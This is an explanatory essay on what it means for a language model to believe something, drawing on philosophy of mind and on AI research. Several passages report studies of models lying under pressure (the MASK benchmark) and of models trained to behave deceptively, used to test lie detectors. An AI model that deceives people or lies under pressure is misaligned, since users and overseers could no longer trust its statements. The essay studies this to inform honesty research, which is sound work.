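# Inferring what an AI model believes from how it behaves

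## What are we asking when we ask what a model believes?

Researchers and users often say that AI language models believe things, usually with only the models' behaviour as evidence. If someone asks a chatbot how hot the oven should be for a cake and it correctly answers 350°F, the answer alone does not show whether the model believes that cakes bake at 350°F or only says so. The model may give that figure because it often follows such a question in the training text, or because the company that runs the chatbot told it to. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that put the figure at 450°F. They expected a model that really believed this to apply the figure as well as repeat it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven.

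### Belief, credence, concept, disposition

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. The word doesn't imply doubt or long reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives ordinary examples, such as believing that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it.

A belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which is roughly what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take other attitudes toward a proposition too, so one person may hope that it will snow tomorrow while another fears it. The content of a belief is what it is about, and so what would make it true. The belief that cakes bake at 350°F is true if cakes do bake at that temperature, regardless of what anyone says.

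Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is likely but far from certain might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a model's belief about a yes-or-no question as a credence. One of their examples is whether a particular player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf.

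The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". For example, the thought that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying (Shea, *Concepts*, 2024). Concepts also have content, which is whatever they apply to. If somebody applies the word "cake" to loaves of bread as well, their belief that "cakes bake at 350°F" differs from the usual one, though the words are the same. Asking what a model believes therefore includes asking which concepts it has.

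A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a case in which someone wraps a glass in packing material and strikes it, and the glass doesn't break. Many philosophers say that the glass was fragile all along and that the packing masked the disposition. Others reply that the wrapped glass has only a disposition to break when struck without packing. The same disagreement will come up for anything whose behaviour depends on its surroundings.

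### A language model's dispositions

A language model takes in text and produces more text. (Many now take images and sound too, which changes nothing here.) At its core is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts and which ordinarily stay fixed afterwards. The context is the whole input to which the model responds, including instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools. Given a context, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The surrounding software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the response is complete. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response:

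π(r | c) = p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here c is the context, r is a response consisting of tokens t₁ to tₙ, and the function π is the model's policy. For the question about cakes, the policy might give a probability of 0.97 to responses that name 350°F and spread the remaining 0.03 over all other responses. Someone who asks twice may get different answers from the same policy. The policy depends on both the model's weights and the rule for drawing tokens, because the people who run the model can change how strongly that rule favours likely tokens.

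A policy is a set of dispositions in mathematical form. Each context is a triggering condition, like a blow to a fragile glass, and the policy gives the probabilities of the model's possible responses, even in contexts that nobody will ever type. If the model can run code or send messages, its responses include those commands, so the policy covers actions as well as conversation. The policy gives the model's dispositional profile, which is everything the model would do across all the conditions it could meet. It doesn't describe what happens inside the network between context and response.

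A developer can instruct a chatbot never to mention temperatures, much as someone can wrap a glass in packing material. The instruction becomes part of the context, and π gives different probabilities with it than without it. The policy doesn't settle whether the model keeps an underlying disposition to answer "350°F". That depends on which contexts we count as fair tests, and people who disagree about the wrapped glass will probably disagree about this too.

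The probability that a model gives an answer can differ from its credence in that answer. Suppose a model's credence in rain is 0.6 and a user demands a yes or a no. The model may well answer yes every time, since yes is the better guess. The probability of a yes is then 1, while the credence is still 0.6. An instruction to lie would make the difference larger.

One set of weights can serve many conversations at once, so Smolin and Wilder distinguish the base model from an instance, which is the model together with the text in its context. If one user mentions that their oven runs 25 degrees cold and another does not, they are talking to two instances of the same model, and those instances may reasonably give different advice.

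An evaluation is a finite set of contexts in which researchers record and score a model's responses. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, for a total of 24,000 contexts per model. These cover a tiny part of a model's policy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible contexts that are just twenty tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the contexts a laboratory could test.

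### What belief is, and what shows that it is there

"Does the model believe it?" combines two questions: what it would be for the model to have this belief, and which observations would show that it does. Almost everyone grants that acting as though a proposition is true is good evidence of believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the disagreement as being over whether a disposition to act that way "is tantamount to" believing the proposition or is merely an outward sign of believing it.

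A thermometer reading of 39°C shows that a patient has a fever, because a fever just is a raised temperature. The reading is also evidence of an infection, which is a separate condition that can be present without a fever. Belief is like the fever according to dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. The same is true of interpretationism, on which a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour as rational. On other views belief is more like the infection, and behaviour is only evidence of it.

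Much of the experimental work gives rules for detecting belief, which readers can easily mistake for accounts of what belief is. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is under no pressure to lie, provided the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. In practice they ask the model three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. They explicitly set aside the debate about real belief. Their rule is a sensible way to detect belief, but it would have strange results as a theory of belief, because the person asking cannot always tell which questions are free of pressure. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong might have given the approved answer to all five questions, however mildly they were worded,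 and the theory would then imply that he believed the purges were right.

A view about the nature of belief does not settle what counts as evidence for it. An evaluation covers only some contexts, so someone who thinks belief is a dispositional profile may want to examine the network's insides for clues to how the model would behave in others. Someone who thinks belief is an inner state can still rely on behaviour, as people do with one another every day. Good evidence does not settle the nature of belief either. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is correct and ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict its next response. If it does, people can welcome the result whatever their view of belief.

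The views disagree about a case that no laboratory will ever face, in which an investigator knows a model's entire policy, meaning how it would respond to every possible input. A dispositionalist who counts only outward behaviour would say that the investigator had nothing left to learn about the model's beliefs, but on the main rival view there might still be a good deal to learn.

### Belief as inner representation

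Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, the representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought". A robot, for example, might store a sentence in its machine language meaning that water is H₂O. When asked what water consists of, it would retrieve the sentence, combine it with others and produce an answer. Fodor thought that human minds work in broadly the same way. Philosophers say that a stored sentence with the right role is in the "belief box".

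To believe a proposition, a model must represent it and be ready to use that representation in drawing conclusions and choosing means to ends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that on a representational view an explicit representation is both necessary and sufficient for belief. The claim of sufficiency seems too strong. A model that can explain why 450°F would burn a cake presumably represents the proposition that cakes bake at 450°F, but rejects it.

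Some representationalists do not think belief requires inner sentences. Fred Dretske holds that a system represents a condition if part of the system has the function of being in a certain state only when that condition holds. Some marine bacteria, for example, contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere, this alignment steers them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them, so the magnets indicate where the safe water is. Dretske does not call this belief. He thinks belief requires an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour.

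Fodor argues for structured representations on the grounds that anyone who can believe that dogs are insipid and cats are resplendent can also entertain the reverse, as we would expect if thoughts have parts that can change places. This is a good reason to think that creatures like us have such representations, but a weaker reason to think that believing consists in having them. The opposing intuition comes from the case of an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, with behaviour and dispositions that are normal by human standards. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even before anyone has looked inside his head.

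Language models are a hard case for representationalists because engineers don't write sentences like "cakes bake at 350°F" into the weights. If a model has a representation with that content, it presumably lies in patterns of activity across the network. Researchers look for these patterns with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property such as truth from a model's internal activations. Language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model in a larger system with files for its observations, plans and goals, look easier. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, suggest that the best candidates for such an agent's beliefs are the sentences in its memory file, which would then be a belief box that anyone could read.

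### Lying, deception and moral status

Whether a model lies depends on what it believes. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that the person believe it to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied even though his statement was true, whereas a chatbot that says 450°F is right because it sincerely but wrongly believes so is only mistaken. Several philosophers would drop the intention to deceive from the definition, but they generally keep the requirement about the speaker's belief. Deception, in the traditional sense, involves the beliefs of both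 parties, because the deceiver intentionally causes someone to have a false belief and knows or believes that it is false.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) show in *Did you lie?* that lie detectors are hard to test when we don't know what a model believes. Suppose developers train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may repeat it as a conditioned reflex, with no sense of asserting a falsehood. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. When a lie detector fails on such a model, the model may not have been lying.

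Conversation alone does little to show what a model believes. When people's actions contradict their words, the actions can reveal what they believe, but Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot does almost nothing besides produce words. If it asserts one thing and later the opposite, it is not obvious which assertion should count as its belief.

The distinction between honesty and accuracy also depends on belief. Ren and colleagues call a model accurate when its belief matches the facts, and count it as lying when its statement differs from its belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

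Developers also refer to belief in their rules for models. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. The rule exempts performative assertions, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's views, so Claude may write a persuasive essay for a position it rejects or play an incompetent baker who gives wrong oven temperatures. Checking whether a model follows this rule requires some way of telling what it believes.

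Some arguments about the moral status of AI systems also start from beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing language agents have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief and desire imply that such an agent has both. On a leading theory of welfare, satisfying an individual's desires makes its life go better. They conclude that the agent has wellbeing, and they deny that it must be conscious to have it.

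*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report co-written by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues for a realistic possibility that some near-future systems will deserve moral consideration because of their agency, even if they aren't conscious. The least demanding kind of agency it considers for this purpose is the capacity to pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. The argument therefore requires that a system with no experiences could have beliefs. It could if a state counts as a belief because of what it does in the system, but not if believing requires conscious feelings about how the world is.

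*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes the step from agency to welfare as contested. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that welfare requires sentience, and that their arguments lead to conclusions harder to accept than those they hope to avoid. One could agree with Veit about welfare and still think the agent in the simulated town believed it was planning a party.

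## How can belief be defined by behaviour in every context?

The simplest way to define a belief by behaviour is to list a few things that anyone who has it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the traditional dispositional view. Its prominent defenders include R. B. Braithwaite, writing in the early 1930s, and Ruth Barcan Marcus, writing in 1990. On this view, someone believes that it will rain if they are generally disposed to act as though it will. This means they would agree when asked, accept anything they realised followed from that belief, look surprised if the day stayed dry, and count on rain when making plans.

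### Why one belief predicts nothing by itself

The standard objection goes back to Roderick Chisholm, who argued in 1957 that no behaviour follows from a belief on its own. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, recounts Chisholm's case of Geronimo, who believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in twenty-five minutes. Geronimo will go there to pick her up only if he wants to and has a fair idea of the way. If he is avoiding her, the same belief will keep him at home.

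A translation of statements about belief into statements about behaviour therefore has to mention desires, or it will be wrong about people who enjoy the rain. But a translation that mentions desires still contains the kind of term it was meant to remove.

In Marcus's definition, a believer acts as if the proposition were true under circumstances that include the believer's own desires and needs. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote alongside Marcus, defined belief and desire as a pair in 1984. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to do what would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to do what would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing and one's other beliefs were true.

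Each of these definitions uses the word that the other defines, but that need not be a fault. Neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 2 gives the value of x alone, but together they do. Geronimo might have walked to the terminal because he wants to meet his aunt and thinks she is arriving there, or because he wants to miss her and thinks she is arriving somewhere else. What he does next will help us tell which, though whether any amount of behaviour would always leave only one explanation is a separate question.

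A method due to Frank Ramsey, which David Lewis applied to the mind in 1972, removes the circle altogether. One first writes down what common sense says about how mental states relate to perception, to behaviour and to one another. Then one replaces each mental term with a variable and says that something fits it. (Rudolf Carnap reinvented this method in the 1950s and called the result "the existentialised form of a theory", according to *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'*.) A tiny theory of umbrellas might come out like this:

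∃x ∃y (dark clouds tend to cause x, and wearing good clothes tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause taking an umbrella)

In words, there are two states, x and y, with these causes and effects. To believe that it will rain is to be in state x, and to desire to stay dry is to be in state y. A serious version would have thousands of clauses, but it too would define all the attitudes at once without using any mental words.

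This answers Chisholm, but it leaves open what counts as a state. If x and y have to be separate conditions of the brain, the sentence is about more than behaviour, since a creature might react to clouds and clothes just as we do without having two such conditions. A dispositionalist therefore has to treat x and y only as ways of grouping a creature's reactions.

### The profile of a belief

Schwitzgebel deals with Chisholm's objection by giving up on translating statements about belief into statements about behaviour alone. He only wants to say when it is right to describe a person as believing something, and he allows his account to mention their other beliefs and desires. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will usually say so if asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. They will conclude that there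 is beer in the house. They may say silently to themselves that there is beer in the fridge, and they will feel surprised if they open the door and find none.

Going to the fridge is behaviour. He calls drawing the conclusion a cognitive disposition, because it leads to another mental state, and feeling surprised a phenomenal disposition, because it is a conscious experience. Together these make up the belief's "dispositional stereotype", the dispositions that people tend to associate with it. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this stereotype closely enough. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and the central ones count for more. He compares this with being hot-tempered, which consists only of a readiness to get angry at small things, to cool off slowly, and so on.

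These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Joe may be too stingy to tell a guest about his beer, or a gunman may have told him to keep quiet. Schwitzgebel calls such failures excused, meaning that they don't count against the belief. How far a failure spreads helps show whether it is excused. If Joe lies to keep his beer, we expect him to open one as soon as the guest leaves. If he denies having any and has no motive to lie, we expect him to make other mistakes too, perhaps buying more on the way home. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could sort all the cases and leaves them to practised judgement.

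The drawback is that someone who likes a theory about what Joe believes can always look for another excuse when he doesn't act as it predicts. Checking whether he also fails to do so in other situations gives some protection, because a genuine excuse implies that Joe will behave normally once the gunman has gone. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues that neither the wider range of dispositions nor the appeal to stereotypes rescues dispositionalism.

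Suppose a household assistant built on a language model has tools to look through a camera in the fridge, order groceries and send messages. The camera shows six bottles of lager on the top shelf. This observation is now part of the context, so we are asking what this instance of the model believes. If it believes there is beer in the fridge, it should say so when the owner asks. It should also leave beer off the weekly order, mention the lager when the owner wants ideas for a guest, and say yes when a visiting parent asks whether there is any alcohol in the house. If the camera later shows an empty shelf, the assistant should report that the beer is gone.

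Excuses work in the same way. Suppose the owner tells the assistant not to let a teenage son know about the beer. If the assistant then tells the son that there is none but still leaves beer off the order, the instruction excuses its denial. If, without any instruction to explain it, the assistant tells the owner that there is plenty of beer and then orders two more cases because the house has run out, it is much less clear what the assistant believes.

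On Schwitzgebel's account, there may be no hidden fact about what someone believes beyond their dispositions. He describes Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana when a friend raises the subject, but is suspicious when he comes home at two in the morning with bloodshot eyes. She is confident one way in some situations and the other way in others, so a credence of 0.6 would not describe her. Once we have described all her dispositions, he says, "the case is closed". The assistant that reports plenty of beer but orders more might be like Geraldine.

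When someone only partly understands a fact, whether we say they believe it can reasonably depend on why we are asking. Suppose a child has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees or warriors. For a quiz on dates, we might well say that she believes it. We could treat a language model that can recite a fact but not use it in the same way.

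### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists start with everything a system does and ask which beliefs and desires would make sense of it. This accounts for Chisholm's point, because they never have to explain behaviour by a single belief.

Daniel Dennett's version begins with prediction. We can use physics to predict a diver's path to the water, but it is easier to predict a jogger's pulse on a hill by relying on what hearts are for. To predict what Heddy will do today, we do best to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to protect her house, then work out what a rational person would do. She will probably board up her windows and stock up on food. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. On his view, having beliefs is just behaving in complex ways that this method predicts simply and fairly well. He accepts that a good enough chess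 machine would have beliefs, for example that its opponent won't give up a rook for a pawn.

Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, using only what the speaker says and does in particular surroundings. Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about the speaker's beliefs in this way.

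In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge an explanation by whether it predicts accurately, covers many different circumstances, and makes predictions that are easy to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts almost nothing, because we have no separate way to tell when the apple wants to. If a friend buys a coffee because she wants one, we can predict that she will stop wanting coffee after several cups and may want it again tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict her behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

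An observer can be wrong about whether a system has beliefs. Someone might talk for an hour with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and decide that it has them. Lederman and Mahowald reply that ELIZA has no beliefs, whatever the user thinks, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better, including its mistakes. Some interpretationists compare beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology needs them. On this version of interpretationism, a system can really have beliefs rather than merely behave as if it did.

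Two explanations may be equally good even though only one of them attributes a certain belief to Heddy. Davidson and Dennett both accept that there may then be no fact about whether she has that belief.

### Concepts as dispositions to classify

Joe may know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but not think that Budweiser is a kind of beer. Whether he believes there is beer in the fridge then depends partly on what his concept of beer covers, which some philosophers think also depends on his dispositions.

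Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagines two linguists studying the German of a man called Karl. They point to animals and ask him whether each is a *Pferd*. One linguist decides that the word means "horse", and the other that it means "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, Karl's answers about real animals can't show which linguist is right. Carnap took W. V. Quine to think that in such a case there is no fact about which is right. Carnap himself proposed that the linguists also ask about possible animals. They could describe a horse-like animal with a single horn, or show Karl a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a *Pferd*. A yes would support "horse or unicorn", and a no would support "horse".

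The class of actual things to which a word applies is its extension. Its intension is the condition that a thing must meet for the word to apply to it. In Carnap's definition, the intension of a word Q for a speaker is the property F if the speaker has a disposition to apply Q to an object y if and only if y has F. To allow for vagueness he uses two properties:

- the speaker says yes to y if and only if y has F₁
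- the speaker says no to y if and only if y has F₂

If y has neither property, the speaker gives no verdict. For example, Karl may have no verdict on whether a creature halfway between a man and a dog is a *Mensch*, because he has never needed to decide. Carnap restricts the definition to observable properties, so it works better for words like "horse" than for words like "mortgage".

Carnap then applies it to a robot. The robot has one input for objects that it can see, another for written descriptions of objects, and a third for the word under test, and it can answer yes, no or neither. An investigator could test the robot case by case, as with Karl, but one who had its blueprint could also calculate its answers, much as an engineer can work out how fast a car will accelerate without driving it. Carnap considers this method more powerful because a calculation can cover every case at once.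 The input for descriptions also allows questions about things that the laws of nature rule out. For example, an investigator can describe a piece of iron that is liquid at 60°F and ask whether the word applies, even though no such piece could be shown to the robot.

A language model resembles Carnap's robot, and its weights are the blueprint. Its developers can use them to calculate its answer about any one case, but they do this by running the model, which is just another test. They usually lack the general answer that Carnap hoped to derive. To find out what our household assistant means by "beer", they would still have to ask it about root beer, alcohol-free lager and beers that nobody has brewed yet.

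Other philosophers say that the content of a concept lies in its role in inference. Someone with the concept of beer will infer from "this is beer" that it is a drink and probably alcoholic, and from "this is a pint of stout" that it is beer. Gilbert Harman defended a view of this kind, on which the content of a mental state depends only on the causes and effects it tends to have. Lederman and Mahowald describe a similar proposal about language models by Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that meaning consists in the relations among concepts. On that proposal, a model could use "beer" meaningfully without ever having seen or tasted any. The proposal conflicts with the common view that a word such as "Shakespeare" refers to the man partly because a causal chain links the word back to him.

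### The claim that these views share

Let π again stand for a system's policy. (For an instance, the text already in its context stays fixed.) If only behaviour matters to belief, then for each proposition p there is some function f such that

Bel(p) = f(π, p)

Here Bel(p) is 1 if the system believes p, 0 if it does not, and a value in between for a case like Geraldine's. The views differ on f. On a version of Schwitzgebel's account without the phenomenal dispositions, f measures how well the policy matches the stereotype for p. For an interpretationist, f depends on whether p is among the beliefs in the set of beliefs and desires that best explains the whole policy. Since Davidson's interpreter also looks at the speaker's surroundings, an interpretationist may want to add these to the formula.

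It follows that two systems with the same policy and the same surroundings have the same beliefs, and that a test result is evidence of a belief, not the belief itself. An evaluation records responses in contexts c₁ to cₙ, but f also depends on other contexts, so it can give different values for two policies that agree on every tested context. For example, two household assistants might both say that there is beer in the fridge, but only one of them would leave it off the shopping order.

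The formula is weaker than dispositionalism. It says that beliefs never differ unless policies do, which would also be true if every system with a given policy happened to have the same internal representations. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), Schwitzgebel says that such covariation is not enough. On the view he calls superficialism, belief consists in surface facts, such as what a system would do and experience, and not in facts about brains or low-level architecture. So two systems with the same policy but different beliefs would refute any view on which behaviour alone makes up belief, but the absence of such a pair would not prove one.

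### What follows for language models

A model that only produces text has no beliefs if belief requires dispositions to move a body, but it may have many if dispositions to use language are enough. The household assistant is an intermediate case, because it can order groceries but cannot open the fridge.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every plausible view based on behavioural and cognitive dispositions, and every plausible form of interpretationism, implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. They add that even a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs on Stalnaker's or Marcus's definition, if it responded to changes around it in ways that served its goals. Some readers will take this as a reason to require more for belief than Stalnaker does.

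Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can already make a case that language models have beliefs. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict its next answer by supposing that it believes what we said about Lu and has some general beliefs about professors. An explanation in terms of training data and weights would also be correct, but nobody could use it to make that prediction. Supposing that the model has beliefs can help even when it makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it constantly contradicted itself about Lu, the explanation would stop working, and if it did this on every subject, it would have no beliefs at all.

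Lederman and Mahowald also offer an argument from names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", plainly Robespierre, who joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone by it. If the model has intentions, we can explain how its new name refers to Robespierre. But the argument depends on the lack of a good alternative explanation, and Lederman and Mahowald regard one as promising, namely that the text has its meaning because of how readers would understand it.

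Schwitzgebel is more cautious and considers each proposition separately. He uses the term "belief*" to mean having the behavioural side of a belief, along with any cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behaviour, whether or not there is any experience. Roughly, a model believes* something if it says so consistently when asked, relies on it when it is relevant to other answers, seldom denies it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and sticks to it unless it receives new evidence. By this standard, he thought in early 2025 that language models probably believed* that Paris is the capital of France. He did not think they had beliefs* about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it first said iron, then worked out that the atomic number must be 27, said that this was also iron, and finally gave the correct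 answer, cobalt. That model is now well out of date, but researchers can ask its successors the same questions.

Schwitzgebel expects talk of belief to become unavoidable with robots. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer and someone secretly moves them. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills. The easiest way to explain the wasted trip is to say that the robot thought the pills were still there. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon say such things without qualification.

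He doesn't think this would be belief in the present sense, because he counts conscious experience as part of the stereotype. A system with no experiences would match much of the stereotype but miss an important part of it, so it would be at best an in-between case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini agree that this follows from his account, but they reject the requirement of conscious experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

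Schwitzgebel would reply that we care about what people feel and silently think as well as what they do. He imagines someone who behaves exactly as if he found plaid dungarees hideous, but who feels only delight on seeing a pair, or experiences nothing but the sound of a trumpet. We would hesitate to say that this person finds them hideous. The example shows that having the wrong experiences can count against a belief, but not that having no experiences would, and Schwitzgebel concedes that people's intuitions probably differ about a being with none at all. The aliens don't settle the question either, since we may credit them with beliefs partly because we suspect that creatures who behave like that feel something.

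If belief requires experience, the formula above holds only for belief*. Someone who knew a model's entire policy would know everything it believes*, but not whether it fully believes any of it.

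## Can two systems behave alike in every context and believe different things?

One pair of systems with the same policy but different beliefs would refute the formula Bel(p) = f(π, p). Philosophers have described several such pairs, along with believers who never behave as believers usually do. Nobody could build most of these systems, but the formula is a claim about what belief is, so it should hold for imaginary systems too.

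### A machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which the second party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they might have the second party reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

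The machine replies sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of its programmers came up with the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, but his case also applies to belief. A language model accepts contexts only up to some maximum length. If we also limit the length of its responses, its policy is a finite table that gives the probability of each response in each context. A machine that stored this table for our household assistant, looked up the current context and drew a response using the listed probabilities would say the same things about the beer in the fridge and place the same grocery orders. If the assistant believes there is beer and the table machine believes nothing, the formula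 is false.

The table would have to cover roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block gets this figure by assuming that an hour's conversation is a hundred sentences long and that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. He replies that a definition still has to cover every possible case, however impractical. Amending the definition to require that a system reply sensibly without such an enormous search would concede Block's point, because it would set a condition on internal processing.

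Interpretationists might instead accept that the machine has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald denied that ELIZA has beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour better than attributing beliefs to it does. Nobody could predict Block's machine by reading 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, but someone who knew Aunt Bertha could often predict it by considering what she would think. By this test the machine may well have beliefs, even though it is a lookup table.

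That is hard to accept. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his ability from them. In the machine's case, the programmers worked out what Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine only looks up what they wrote. For anyone who shares this judgement, Block's case is a counterexample to definitions of belief in terms of outward behaviour.

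The case's implications are less clear for definitions of belief that include cognitive dispositions, such as a readiness to draw conclusions. The table machine's only changing state is its place in the table, and each remark moves it to a new place that leads to different replies. The machine therefore draws conclusions if that just means entering a state that affects later behaviour, but not if it means forming a separate state that can combine with others. A definition that also requires conscious experience will exclude the machine if, as most people would assume, it has none.

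### A believer who never lets on

In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or scream. They admit to being in pain, but only in a pleasant voice. Their descendants, the "super-super-spartans", do not even admit it. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, while behaving just like someone who feels nothing.

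Putnam concluded that pain usually causes pain behaviour but is not the same thing as that behaviour. He compared pain to polio. Once doctors discovered the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio.

For a version about belief, suppose Ines belongs to a sect whose members believe the king is an impostor but think it shameful to show this belief. She toasts him, defends his claim to the throne and bets money on it. Her neighbour Tomas does all the same things because he thinks the king is genuine. Ines's wish to conform offsets her different belief, much as different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same choices. The only difference is that she silently thinks "impostor" whenever she raises her glass.

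Joe, who lied about his beer, would open one when his guest left. Ines never drops her pretence, but her policy also includes what she would do in situations that never arise. Putnam imagines that we convert a super-spartan to our way of thinking, after which he shows pain like anyone else. Similarly, if a prophet persuaded Ines that her sect no longer required secrecy, she would presumably denounce the king, and Tomas would not. In that case their policies differ even if no prophet ever comes. To make the policies match, we have to suppose that nothing could persuade Ines to speak, which makes her a much stranger person, though not obviously an impossible one.

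A behaviourist might object that nobody could ever find out about such a person. Putnam replies that we could examine his brain. He imagines scientists detecting waves from human brains and finding a simple way to decode them into English. If the decoded sentences matched what ordinary people said they were thinking, and a super-super-spartan's brain worked like theirs, decoding a complaint of pain from his brain would be good evidence that he was in pain.

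Ines is a good counterexample to purely behavioural definitions, provided that total concealment is possible. She is not a counterexample to Schwitzgebel's account, because her private thoughts and feelings match the belief that the king is an impostor, and her loyalty to the sect excuses the mismatch in her behaviour. The case would be much weaker if she never had the thought, never relied on it in her reasoning and would not be surprised to learn that the king was genuine. It would then be odd to insist that she believed it, even if some record of the proposition existed in her brain.

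A language model that hid a belief in every context would need something like Ines's silent thoughts. Any reasoning the model writes out before it answers is part of its response, and so part of its policy. Anything like her thoughts would therefore have to be in the network's activity, and people disagree about whether any of that activity counts as thinking.

### Twin Earth

In a famous case that Putnam published in 1975, two people are physically alike down to the last molecule (ignoring the water in their bodies), yet they seem to believe different things. Wayne lives on Earth. His duplicate, Dwayne, lives on Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain twater, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Both say "water is clear", but it seems natural to think that Wayne's belief is about water and Dwayne's is about twater. Externalism is the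 view that content can depend in this way on a believer's surroundings or past.

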